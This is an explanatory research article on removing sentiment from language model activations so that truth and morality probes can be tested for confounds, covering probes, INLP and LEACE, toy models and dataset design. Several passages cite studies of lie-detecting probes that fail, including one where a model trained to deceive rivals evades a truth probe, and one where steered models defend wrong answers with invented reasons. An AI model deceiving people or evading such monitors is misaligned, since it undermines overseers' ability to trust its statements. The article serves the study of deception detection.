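# Erasing sentiment from language model activations before probing for truth or morality

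## How sentiment can pass for truth or morality in a probe

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which contain a good deal of information about the text. Researchers usually recover this information with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true or whether the act it describes is wrong. A reliable truth probe would be useful because it might catch a model stating something that its activations represent as false. But true statements and good deeds often make more pleasant reading than falsehoods and crimes, so a probe trained on such examples may have learned to detect sentiment instead. Sentiment here means how positive or negative a text or the thing it describes is; some researchers call it valence. One way to check for this problem is to remove sentiment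 from the activations and test whether a probe can still find truth or morality in what remains.

### Activations and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of processing stages called layers. After each layer, the model has a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token, called the *activation* at that layer and token. Many papers call it the "hidden state" or "residual stream". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes it as a running sum, in which each layer adds its output to the vector it receives from the earlier layers. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 8,192 numbers. Experimenters often use the activation at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement.

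A single coordinate of an activation is usually hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated concepts. Combinations of coordinates tend to be easier to interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so one vector represents the change of gender wherever it occurs. A *direction* is a line of this kind in the space of activations, along which a concept varies. The survey also lists concepts that have no such direction, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

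Sentiment seems to correspond to a direction in a model's activations. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) fitted this direction by several methods on invented film reviews, and all of them gave nearly the same result. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found a sentiment direction without positive or negative labels, by averaging the activations of about fifty short passages for each of nine emotion categories and taking the direction along which the nine averages spread the most. Deleting that direction from the activations of three models lowered their accuracy at classifying sentiment by between 5.5 and 37.2 percentage points, whereas deleting random directions lowered it by less than one point. Sentiment is therefore easy to find in these models and they make some use of it, so a probe could plausibly pick it up by accident.

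### How a probe reads an activation

The simplest way to find a direction for truth is the *difference of means*. Take a set of true statements and a set of false ones, average the activations within each set, and subtract:

w = (mean activation of true statements) − (mean activation of false statements)

The score of a new activation x is w·x, the sum of the products of matching coordinates of w and x. A high score means x lies towards the true end of the line. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, made a morality direction in this way from 48 sentences about morally good actions and 48 about bad ones.

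A difference-of-means score is a *linear probe*, a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, w·x + c, where the constant c shifts the cut-off. Linear probes differ in how they choose the weights. Logistic regression, the most common method, adjusts them until the predicted probabilities fit the training labels as well as possible, and it can give a different answer from difference-of-means on the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points out that when a second feature lies along a line that partly overlaps the truth line, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the second feature to avoid interference. The tilted weights may separate the examples better but point less exactly along the truth line.

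Two numbers describe how well a probe does, and both should be measured on statements that were not used in training. *Accuracy* is the share of statements the probe labels correctly. It depends on the cut-off and on how common each label is. If 70% of the statements are true, a classifier that always answers "true" scores 70%. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends on neither. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value of 0 means that the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round, so its scores are informative but reversed.

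Truth probes look very good by these measures. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B. These ranged from definitions ("A triangle has three sides") to ethics, where the "true" items describe behaviour that people generally accept as right ("I told the jury the correct information"). Every probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on new examples of the kind it was trained on.

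### What a high score can hide

Suppose someone collects 100 statements, half of them true, without thinking about sentiment. The numbers and examples here are invented.

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | 45 statements, such as "Vaccination eradicated smallpox" | 5 statements, such as "The *Titanic* sank on its first voyage" |
| **False** | 5 statements, such as "A kiss cures malaria" | 45 statements, such as "Most airline flights end in a crash" |

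A probe with no access to truth could give every pleasant statement a score of 1 and every unpleasant one a score of 0, then label the pleasant ones true. It would classify 90% of the statements correctly. Its AUROC would also be 0.90, because it would rank 81% of the true–false pairs correctly and tie on another 18%, and ties count as half. A researcher who saw only these figures might well report that the model represents truth.

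Moral examples invite the same mistake, probably more often. Cho and colleagues' test sentences include "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" and "I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients". On a scale from −10 to +10, human raters scored the first at 9.05 for morality and the second at −8.14, and most readers would also find the first more pleasant. There are exceptions, since telling a friend that her dog has died is decent but sad, and a party paid for with stolen money can be great fun, but a dataset includes such cases only if someone deliberately adds them.

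Outside invented tables, the link between sentiment and truth may be weak. *Characteristics of Political Misinformation Over the Past Decade* (2024) scored claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a sentiment scale from −1 to +1. The misinformation averaged −0.08 and the accurate statements −0.03, a difference too small for a reader to notice. A dataset written for an experiment could have a much stronger link, in either direction.

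Sentiment is more closely tied to morality than to truth. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) used word vectors to predict how morally positive words are, and its predictions correlated significantly with people's ratings of how pleasant the words are. There is a similar overlap inside language models. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) located the components that shift moral verdicts in 14 open models. The same components also shift verdicts on manners, on prudence, and on phrases that describe something good or bad happening to a person, with no action to judge. The experiment tested the models' answers rather than probes, so it makes it plausible that a morality probe would confuse sentiment with morality, but does not demonstrate it.

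*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that probes can learn the wrong property. It tested published truth and lie probes on questions where the correct answer broke an instruction. In one example, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is correct but wrongly formatted, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the format. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain true and false statements scored 0.070, because it ranked the false answer that followed the instruction above the true one that didn't almost every time. All but one of the other published probes also scored below 0.5, and the exception gives reversed scores on several of the other tests. Instruction-following is a different confounder from sentiment, but the mechanism is the one shown in the table, where two properties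 occur together in the training data and the probe tracks the one its maker did not intend.

In the extreme case, all 50 true statements would be pleasant and all 50 false ones unpleasant. The truth and sentiment labels would then be identical, so training a truth probe would be the same calculation as training a sentiment probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a model that sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it honestly to an ally and reversed to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer always agree. For a model that had learned to deceive rivals, a truth probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 AUROC on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore contained the true bit, but the first probe's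 training data could not distinguish it from the expected answer. In the table above, only the ten exceptions can separate truth from sentiment.

Methods that look for truth without labels are even more likely to find sentiment instead, because they tend to pick up the most prominent feature. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) appended the word "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts about reviews. The methods then sorted the prompts by that word, and their accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. In a search for truth, sentiment could just as easily be the distracting feature. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports a less artificial case, in which nearly all the methods followed a claim's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the claim was correct.

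### Erasing sentiment and probing again

The test compares how well two truth probes score on new statements. The first is trained on the original activations, and the second on activations changed so that a linear probe can no longer predict sentiment from them. The second probe has to be trained from scratch because the first one's weights were fitted to the original activations. The test for morality is the same, with moral labels in place of truth labels. If the score drops to chance, the original probe seems to have relied on sentiment. If it hardly changes, the activations seem to contain information about truth that is separate from sentiment. Either conclusion could be wrong, since erasure can remove some information about truth along with the sentiment, and it can also leave some sentiment behind.

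The tools for the middle step, erasing sentiment, come from fairness researchers, who wanted text representations that did not carry a person's gender, race or age into decisions about jobs and loans. An early method (2016) found the main directions in which the vectors of paired words such as "he" and "she" differed, and removed those directions from other words' vectors. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) found that gender was spread over dozens to hundreds of directions. It introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions from data and removes them one after another. INLP cut a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words from 100% to 49.3%. A later method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), achieves the same goal with a single formula. INLP and LEACE work as readily on sentiment as on gender, given examples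 labeled for sentiment.

### A toy model

Real activations have too many coordinates to follow by hand, so a model with two coordinates will stand in for them in the calculations that follow:

x = z·a + y·b + noise

Here x is the activation of a statement, z is its sentiment (+1 for pleasant, −1 for unpleasant), and y is its truth (+1 for true, −1 for false). In a moral version, y is +1 for a moral act and −1 for an immoral one. The sentiment direction is a = (1, 0) and the truth direction is b = (0.6, 0.8). The noise represents everything else about the statement. It has mean zero and does not depend on z or y, and its two coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Without the noise, only four activations are possible.

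| Statement | z | y | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and true | +1 | +1 | (1.6, 0.8) |
| Pleasant and false | +1 | −1 | (0.4, −0.8) |
| Unpleasant and true | −1 | +1 | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| Unpleasant and false | −1 | −1 | (−1.6, −0.8) |

Both directions have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0 and identical directions have a cosine of 1, so these two overlap a good deal. Marks and Tegmark use a similar picture, in which the directions for truth and another feature are not perpendicular. Such overlap may well be normal. Many researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than their activations have coordinates, in which case the directions cannot all be perpendicular.

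The effect shows in the first coordinate, the score along the sentiment direction, which is 1.2 higher for a true statement than for a false one with the same sentiment. Suppose the four kinds of statement are equally common, so that truth and sentiment are uncorrelated, and ignore the noise. A probe that uses only this coordinate, with its cut-off at zero, classifies every statement's sentiment correctly but is right about truth only half the time. Its AUROC for truth is still 0.75, because the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a true kind with a false kind.

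That 0.75 comes entirely from the overlap between the directions, which is a property of the model. Separately, the labels z and y may be correlated, depending on which statements someone collected. With the 45–5–5–45 split of the invented dataset, the same sentiment probe would reach 90% accuracy on truth and an AUROC of 0.99.

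## Deciding what counts as sentiment and building the data

A linear eraser takes activations and labels and removes whatever linear information predicts the labels. The labels might mark cheerful adjectives, for example, or record a model's own rating of each text, and the eraser would remove different information in each case. An experimenter has to decide what the labels should mark before erasing anything. This is easy to get wrong because people use the word "positive" for several properties that usually occur together.

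### What a sentiment label can mark

Four properties matter here. *Tone* is how warm or harsh the wording is. *Pleasantness* belongs to the thing the text describes, whatever the wording. *Social desirability* is how good a statement makes the person in it look. A *verdict* is the model's own approval or agreement. Some invented sentences pull them apart:

| Sentence | Tone | Pleasantness | Social desirability | Likely verdict |
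|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two plus two is four." | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Agreement |
| "Chocolate cures cancer." | Neutral | Pleasant | Neutral | Disagreement |
| "Hooray, the flood drowned the whole village!" | Cheerful | Unpleasant | Bad | Disapproval |
| "I have cried every night since my son died." | Sad | Unpleasant | Neutral | None |

Whether labels measure pleasantness or social desirability can change a result. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 language models and found one component that accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the models' scores. To help identify the component, they had three people rate questionnaire items on several scales, including valence (how pleasant the described condition would be to have) and social desirability (how other people would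 judge someone who admitted to it). A private struggle, for example, is unpleasant but needn't make anyone look bad. Across 289 items, both ratings correlated with how strongly an item was tied to the component, at −0.316 for valence and −0.385 for desirability. When all six rated properties went into one regression, desirability kept a coefficient of −0.406, while valence dropped to 0.033, with a confidence interval that included zero. With only the valence ratings, a researcher would have attributed to valence an association that seems to come from desirability. The study used questionnaire answers rather than activations, but an eraser fitted to valence labels could similarly remove desirability.

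Desirability is the wrong label to erase in an experiment on morality, and pleasantness is a safer choice. People judge others favorably largely for behaving well, so a desirability label is close to a moral label, and erasing it would remove the moral information the probe is meant to find.

The verdict also needs to be separated from warmth. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes a model that echoes a user's false claim, despite giving the right answer when asked neutrally, from one that agrees because the claim is correct. It treats praise ("You are brilliant") as a third behaviour, which can accompany a right or wrong claim. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that agreement and praise can each occur without the other. The two are therefore distinct by definition, but whether activations keep agreement and pleasantness separate is an empirical question.

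### How researchers have found sentiment directions

The early study of film reviews, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, compared five ways of finding a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models. Difference of means and logistic regression use labels. Two other methods work without them, either by sorting the activations into two clusters or by finding the line along which they vary most (principal component analysis). The fifth method trains a direction so that swapping two activations' positions along it changes the model's answer. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosines of 0.726 to 0.991 with each other and at most 0.024 with a random direction.

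The study then tested whether Pythia-2.8b uses the direction by deleting it at every token and layer on real film reviews the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, and the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers shrank by 71%. Deleting random directions changed each figure by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the direction matters for classifying reviews. But the labels record whether the reviewer liked the film, so they mix the review's tone with the reviewer's verdict.

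Work from 2026 mostly starts from emotions instead. Deleting Radwan's nine-emotion direction lowered accuracy on film reviews by between 5.5 percentage points (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) and 37.2 points (Qwen3-8B). Used as a classifier in the Llama model, the direction reached an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained on 6,920 labeled sentences. This result depended on averaging over whole paragraphs. With only the nine emotion words, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

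van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used 171 emotions and nine short stories for each. They averaged the activations for each emotion, removed components common in neutral text, and found the line along which the 171 averages varied most. Positions on this line correlated with human valence ratings at up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. They did no steering or deletion, so these figures show where valence can be read and leave open whether the models use it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, fitted two directions, one for valence and one for arousal (how calm or excited a text is), in three Llama and Qwen models. The directions correlated with human ratings of 44,728 words.

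The random-direction controls in these studies are weaker than they look. Activations vary far more along some directions than along others, and a random direction usually captures so little of the variation that deleting it barely changes the activation. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured the problem in two Qwen2.5 models. Deleting the space spanned by eight emotion directions lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger, while deleting random spaces with the same number of dimensions lowered it by less than one point. But in the larger model, the emotion space accounted for 8.10% of the activations' squared length, and the random spaces accounted for only 0.35%.

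Khan and colleagues then scaled the emotion deletion down until both changes were the same size. The extra loss from deleting emotion shrank to 2.39 and 1.10 points on tweets. On film reviews it was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither effect survived a correction for multiple comparisons. This adjustment probably goes too far. Squared length grows with the square of the fraction deleted, so bringing 8.10% down to 0.35% means deleting only about a fifth of the emotion component. A better control would delete directions that hold as much variation as the emotion directions but are unrelated to sentiment. Radwan gave the random directions the same length as the sentiment direction, but a direction's length doesn't affect what projecting it out removes. The drops of up to 37.2 points show that deleting the sentiment direction does damage, but not how much of that damage is specific to sentiment.

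Erasing a single direction may also not be enough. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote good and bad versions of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. They wrote each version in eight styles, including formal, casual and child-friendly, for a total of 3,536 texts. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, they subtracted the activation of each bad version from that of the matching good version. The average difference over many events pointed almost the same way as the direction from the training events, with median cosines between 0.953 and 0.975. For a typical pair, however, this direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Some of the remainder comes from wording, because good and bad outcomes need different words, and some varied systematically with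 style. Training examples for an eraser should therefore come in several styles, or the eraser may miss sentiment that appears only in some of them.

### The Valence-Assent Axis

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that models judge what is good and what is true along one shared line, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis. This is the most direct challenge to separating sentiment from truth. If they are right, erasing sentiment should also damage the model's representation of truth, no matter how carefully someone builds the data.

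They began with 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The main model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, supported or opposed each one, either by choosing A or B or by giving a number from 0 to 9. For 134 statements, chosen so that support and opposition were about equally common, they took the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. They used the first principal component of these activations, the direction along which the activations vary most, as the "judgment axis". At layer 28 of 48, it explained 26.3% of the variance and correlated with the model's decision at 0.892. No other component correlated with the decision above 0.3. The axes from the two answer formats also matched best at layer 28, at 0.761.

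They then built two axes for comparison. For valence, they asked the model whether each of 80 words was positive or negative. For truth, they asked whether statements about the order of two letters in the alphabet were right or wrong. They again took the first principal component in both cases. The words' scores on the judgment and valence axes correlated at 0.964. Scores on the judgment and truth axes correlated at 0.995 for the letter statements and at 0.988 for a thousand sums, half of them wrong.

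Lu and colleagues used steering to test whether the axis affects answers, adding multiples of it to the model's activations. Pushing in the "support" direction made the model rate news headlines as more positive. It also shifted choices between pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on the choice between "apple" and "banana". When they pushed against the correct answer on factual questions, the model gave more wrong answers and often invented reasons for them. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, it wrote that *i* comes before *h*. Steering shifted value judgments and headline ratings in all eight models they tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

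### Is it an axis of truth or of verdicts?

The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 compare the scores of particular words and statements, so they don't show that the axes are nearly the same line. If the activations in a task form two tight clusters, one for "right" and one for "wrong", then scores on any two directions that separate the clusters will correlate at nearly 1, even when the directions are far apart. Comparing the axes directly, coordinate by coordinate, gives 0.556 for judgment and valence and 0.640 for judgment and truth. Both overlaps are substantial, close to the 0.6 in the toy model, but deleting the judgment axis would leave most of the truth axis in place.

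Every prompt that defined an axis asked for a verdict (support or oppose, positive or negative, right or wrong), and every activation came from the point where the model was about to give it. The component the axes share could therefore simply be a favourable answer, a general "yes" as opposed to "no". The letter task allows a check because models sometimes get it wrong, and in those cases their verdict differs from the correct answer. The table gives the similarities between the axes for all eight models, along with how well scores in the letter task predicted the model's own answer and the correct one.

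| Model | Judgment and valence axes | Judgment and truth axes | AUROC for the model's answer | AUROC for the correct answer | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.617 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.327 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.684 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.555 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.677 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
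| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.556 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.473 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.595 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

In seven of the eight models, the scores predict the model's own answer better than the correct answer. The gap is clearest in Gemma, at 1.000 against 0.706. This makes the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's near-perfect correlation with truth less impressive, since that model answered 92% of the questions correctly and its verdicts nearly matched the truth. In the largest model, the scores predict the correct answer better, so tracking the model's verdict doesn't explain every result. Mistral's results are also odd, because it answered at chance but its scores ranked true statements above false ones fairly well. This suggests that it gave nearly every question the same answer while its activations still carried some information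 about the truth.

The steering results also fit a verdict axis better than a truth axis. Some steered responses stated the facts correctly and then gave an answer that contradicted them, so steering had changed the verdict while the factual knowledge was still available. Lu and colleagues come close to this reading when they describe the axis as a signal for assent and expect it to matter little for a question like "3 + 8 = ?", which requires no stance. Reversing the question would be a sharper test, but none of the study's prompts did this. If the prompt is "Is this statement false?", the right answer for a true statement is "no", so a verdict axis should flip and a truth axis should not.

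Sun and colleagues' valence directions show a similar link between pleasantness and assent. Steering models along these directions also changed how often they refused requests and how sycophantic they were. The researchers propose that the words models use to refuse and to comply differ in valence and arousal, so steering makes one set of words more likely.

The way sentiment data is collected can therefore affect the erasure test. Suppose an experimenter asks a model whether each text is positive or negative, collects the activations just before the answer, and trains a sentiment eraser on them. The eraser will probably remove part of the general verdict as well as sentiment. Applied to activations from a "right or wrong?" prompt, it would then lower the truth probe's score, and the experimenter might conclude that the model's representation of truth was mostly sentiment. It is safer to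 give the model plain statements with no question attached and to use labels from people. The model may still form a verdict on each statement, but the prompt doesn't require one.

### Building the dataset

The remedy for labels that occur together is to write examples in which they don't. In a *two-by-two design*, half of the true statements are pleasant and half unpleasant, and the same goes for the false ones. Cho and colleagues crossed moral with grammatical quality in this way, using 68 sentences. For truth and sentiment, each topic should supply all four kinds of statement, so that the topic predicts neither label. Adding negation doubles the number to eight:

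| | Without negation | With negation |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasant and true** | "Penicillin can cure strep throat." | "Penicillin cannot cause rabies." |
| **Pleasant and false** | "Penicillin can cure rabies." | "Penicillin cannot cause anaphylactic shock." |
| **Unpleasant and true** | "Penicillin can cause anaphylactic shock." | "Penicillin cannot cure rabies." |
| **Unpleasant and false** | "Penicillin can cause rabies." | "Penicillin cannot cure strep throat." |

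Negating a statement reverses its truth and usually its pleasantness too, so each sentence in the left column has its negation in the opposite cell on the right. Without the right column, "cure" would always be pleasant and "cause" always unpleasant, and an eraser could remove the difference between the two verbs while leaving sentiment in place. With both columns, neither the verb nor the word "cannot" predicts sentiment by itself. The dataset would still need dozens of topics with different verbs, since an eraser trained only on sentences about penicillin may learn something specific to medicine.

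Negation matters for the truth probe as well. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) wrote each fact in four forms and computed one truth direction from the affirmative statements and another from the negated ones:

t_A = (mean of affirmative true) − (mean of affirmative false)

t_N = (mean of negated true) − (mean of negated false)

The sum of the two gives a general truth direction, and their difference gives a direction for how truth interacts with negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns t_A, which mixes the general truth direction with the negation-dependent one.

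For morality, the four cells might look like this:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral** | "She taught her neighbour's children to swim." | "She sat with her neighbour as he died." |
| **Immoral** | "She spent a sunny week in Venice on her neighbour's stolen credit card." | "She beat her neighbour until he bled." |

Researchers have to decide whose pleasure counts. The week in Venice was pleasant for the thief but not for the neighbour, and a reader may find the whole sentence unpleasant. The "immoral but pleasant" cell is easiest to fill if raters judge how pleasant the events were for the person who acted, but this might leave the reader's displeasure in the activations. Asking raters for their own reaction as readers avoids that problem but makes the cell much harder to fill. There may be no fully satisfactory answer, so it seems best to collect both ratings and report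 which one was used to fit the eraser.

The raters should also score tone and social desirability separately, and they shouldn't see the truth or moral labels. All versions of a topic should be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Du and colleagues split their data by event, with 155 events for training, 33 for choosing settings and 33 for testing.

The next step is to choose which token to take activations from. The full stop at the end of a plain statement is a good choice because it is the same token in every example and models seem to gather sentiment information at punctuation. In one experiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Pythia-2.8b was given a prompt saying that one person loves parties and another hates them, and then had to predict how one of them would feel about an invitation. Swapping in activations from the opposite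 phrases, but leaving those at the commas unchanged, reduced the gap between the model's scores for the two answers by 38%. Swapping only the activations at the commas reduced it by 37%.

The layer is harder to choose in advance because models differ a lot. Van der Ben and colleagues found almost no valence in the first half of Apertus-8B and a strong signal from about layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, valence was strongest at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on the stories, and with one set of stories it had nearly vanished by layer 18. Radwan's direction worked best at layer 31 in Qwen3-8B and was at chance halfway through the model. The valence direction can also change from one layer to the next, so the eraser and the truth probe must use the same layer.

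Very early layers are a poor choice for another reason. In GPT-2 small, a negated word such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" scores as negative at first, but its score usually changes sign by the tenth layer. Across 27 such examples, between 78% and 100% flipped, depending on how the direction was fitted. Before the flip, the activations may represent "cure" and "cannot" without yet combining them. A sentiment eraser would then have little to remove, and the truth probe would pass the test for the wrong reason. As a precaution, the experimenter can check on the development data, before any erasure, that a sentiment probe works on both negated and affirmative statements. The experimenter should then choose a layer, or commit to reporting all of them, before looking at any result after erasure.

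The last step before fitting anything is to compute the correlation between the two labels. With n for the number of statements of each kind, it is

φ = (n_pleasant,true × n_unpleasant,false − n_pleasant,false × n_unpleasant,true) / √(n_pleasant × n_unpleasant × n_true × n_false)

For the invented dataset with 45, 5, 5 and 45 statements, φ = (2025 − 25) / 2500 = 0.8. With four equal cells, φ is 0. Recomputing φ separately for the training and test sets is worthwhile, as is recomputing it after removing bad examples, which may come mostly from one cell.

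Even with equal cells, sentiment can correlate with truth if true statements are rated more pleasant than false ones within each sentiment category. Suppose the average ratings are +3 for pleasant truths, +1 for pleasant falsehoods, −1 for unpleasant truths and −3 for unpleasant falsehoods. Then φ is 0, but if every statement had exactly its cell's average rating, the ratings would correlate with truth at 1/√5, about 0.45. An eraser trained on the ratings could then remove some of the truth signal too. Rewriting or swapping statements until this correlation is also close to zero is tedious, but much easier than correcting for it after the data is built.

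## Erasing sentiment with iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes sentiment directions one after another. It is easy to run, but it often deletes much more than the target concept, and the toy model shows why.

### The algorithm

Training a linear classifier on the sentiment labels gives a vector of weights. Scale this vector to length 1 and call it w₁. The first projection subtracts from each activation its component along w₁:

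P₁x = x − (w₁·x)w₁, or as a matrix, P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The *nullspace* of w₁ is the set of vectors whose product with w₁ is zero, and P₁ moves each activation to the nearest point in that set. The first classifier is now useless, because it gives every text the same score. A new classifier trained on the projected activations may still work, though, and its weights w₂ define a second projection, P₂. After n rounds, the complete eraser is the product

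P = PₙPₙ₋₁ … P₂P₁

The directions w₁, w₂ and so on are perpendicular to each other. If training starts from zero weights and uses a standard convex loss, each step adds multiples of the training activations to the weights. In round two, none of those activations has a component along w₁, so w₂ can't have one either. The cross terms in the product then vanish, which leaves

P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ − … − wₙwₙᵀ

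With two sentiment labels, n rounds remove n dimensions, and applying P twice has the same effect as applying it once. Rounding errors build up in a long product of matrices, so in each round the original code by Ravfogel and colleagues recomputes P from all the directions found so far and applies it to the original activations.

INLP stops when accuracy on held-out statements falls to the *majority rate*, which is the accuracy from always guessing the more common label. The majority rate is 50% in a balanced dataset.

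A single round of projection distorts the activations fairly little, but repeating it causes problems. Each round changes the distance between two activations by at most the difference between their scores on the deleted direction, so two texts with equal scores stay exactly as far apart as before.

### INLP in the toy model

Take the toy model with all four kinds of statement equally common and almost no noise. The pleasant statements average (1, 0) and the unpleasant ones (−1, 0), so the two groups differ, on average, only in the first coordinate. The best sentiment classifier nevertheless uses both coordinates. The first one equals z + 0.6y, which mixes some truth in with the sentiment, and the second equals 0.8y. Subtracting 0.75 times the second from the first cancels the truth. Scaled to length 1, the resulting weights are w₁ = (0.8, −0.6), and the score is

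w₁·x = 0.8(z + 0.6y) − 0.6(0.8y) = 0.8z

This classifier identifies sentiment perfectly. The first round deletes the classifier's direction, leaving only the perpendicular one, (0.6, 0.8). A statement's position along this remaining direction is 0.6z + y. The table also shows the effects of a second round and of deleting the difference between the two group averages instead.

| Statement | Original activation | After round one | After round two | After deleting the difference of averages |
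|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and true | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Pleasant and false | (0.4, −0.8) | −0.4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Unpleasant and true | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Unpleasant and false | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | 0 | −0.8 |

After round one, a single threshold can still classify sentiment with 75% accuracy, because a cut-off at −1 puts three of the four kinds of statement on the correct side. Truth remains perfectly separable, since every true statement is above zero and every false one is below. In round two, any classifier has to use the one remaining direction. Deleting it moves every statement to the same point, and accuracy on truth falls to 50%.

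The second coordinate of the original activations encoded truth and no sentiment, but an experimenter who saw only this final score would wrongly conclude that the truth probe had relied on sentiment.

Stopping earlier doesn't fully solve the problem. After round one, logistic regression would place its cut-off at zero, by symmetry, and classify sentiment correctly only half the time. The usual stopping rule, which is based on accuracy, would therefore end the run with sentiment still present. The remaining sentiment would show up in the classifier's log loss (the penalty that logistic regression minimises), which would be 0.55, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess. A stricter stopping rule would destroy truth in this example.

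### Why INLP needs many rounds

*LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced least-squares concept erasure, shows that an edit of this kind stops every linear predictor from achieving a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess if and only if it removes the difference between the class averages. In the toy model this difference is (2, 0), and round one reduces its length from 2 to 1.2.

More generally, if c is the cosine between the classifier's direction and the difference of averages, one round leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the difference. In the toy model c is 0.8, so 60% remains. If c were 0.1, 99.5% would remain. A classifier trained on real activations can adjust its weights to cancel hundreds of interfering features, much as the toy classifier cancels truth, and each adjustment may turn its direction further from the difference of averages. This is probably the main reason INLP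 takes so many rounds.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved the same point for least-squares regression. The first direction INLP removes is the best predictor of the label, which generally differs from the one direction whose removal would be enough. They proposed R-LACE, an adversarial method that searches for the projection that most harms the best possible classifier. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes INLP as a sequential counterpart of this kind of search. Each INLP round removes exactly what the current classifier uses, regardless of what the next one could use.

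### How much INLP removed in practice

The early experiments mostly erased gender, but they show how many rounds INLP can take. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors. They also used INLP on 393,423 short biographies, aiming to erase the subject's gender while still predicting their profession. For activations from BERT, an early language model with 768 coordinates, they trained 300 classifiers in sequence, and accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With simple word counts in place of activations, 100 rounds raised accuracy slightly, from 78.2% to 80.1%, so erasing gender doesn't always make the profession harder to predict.

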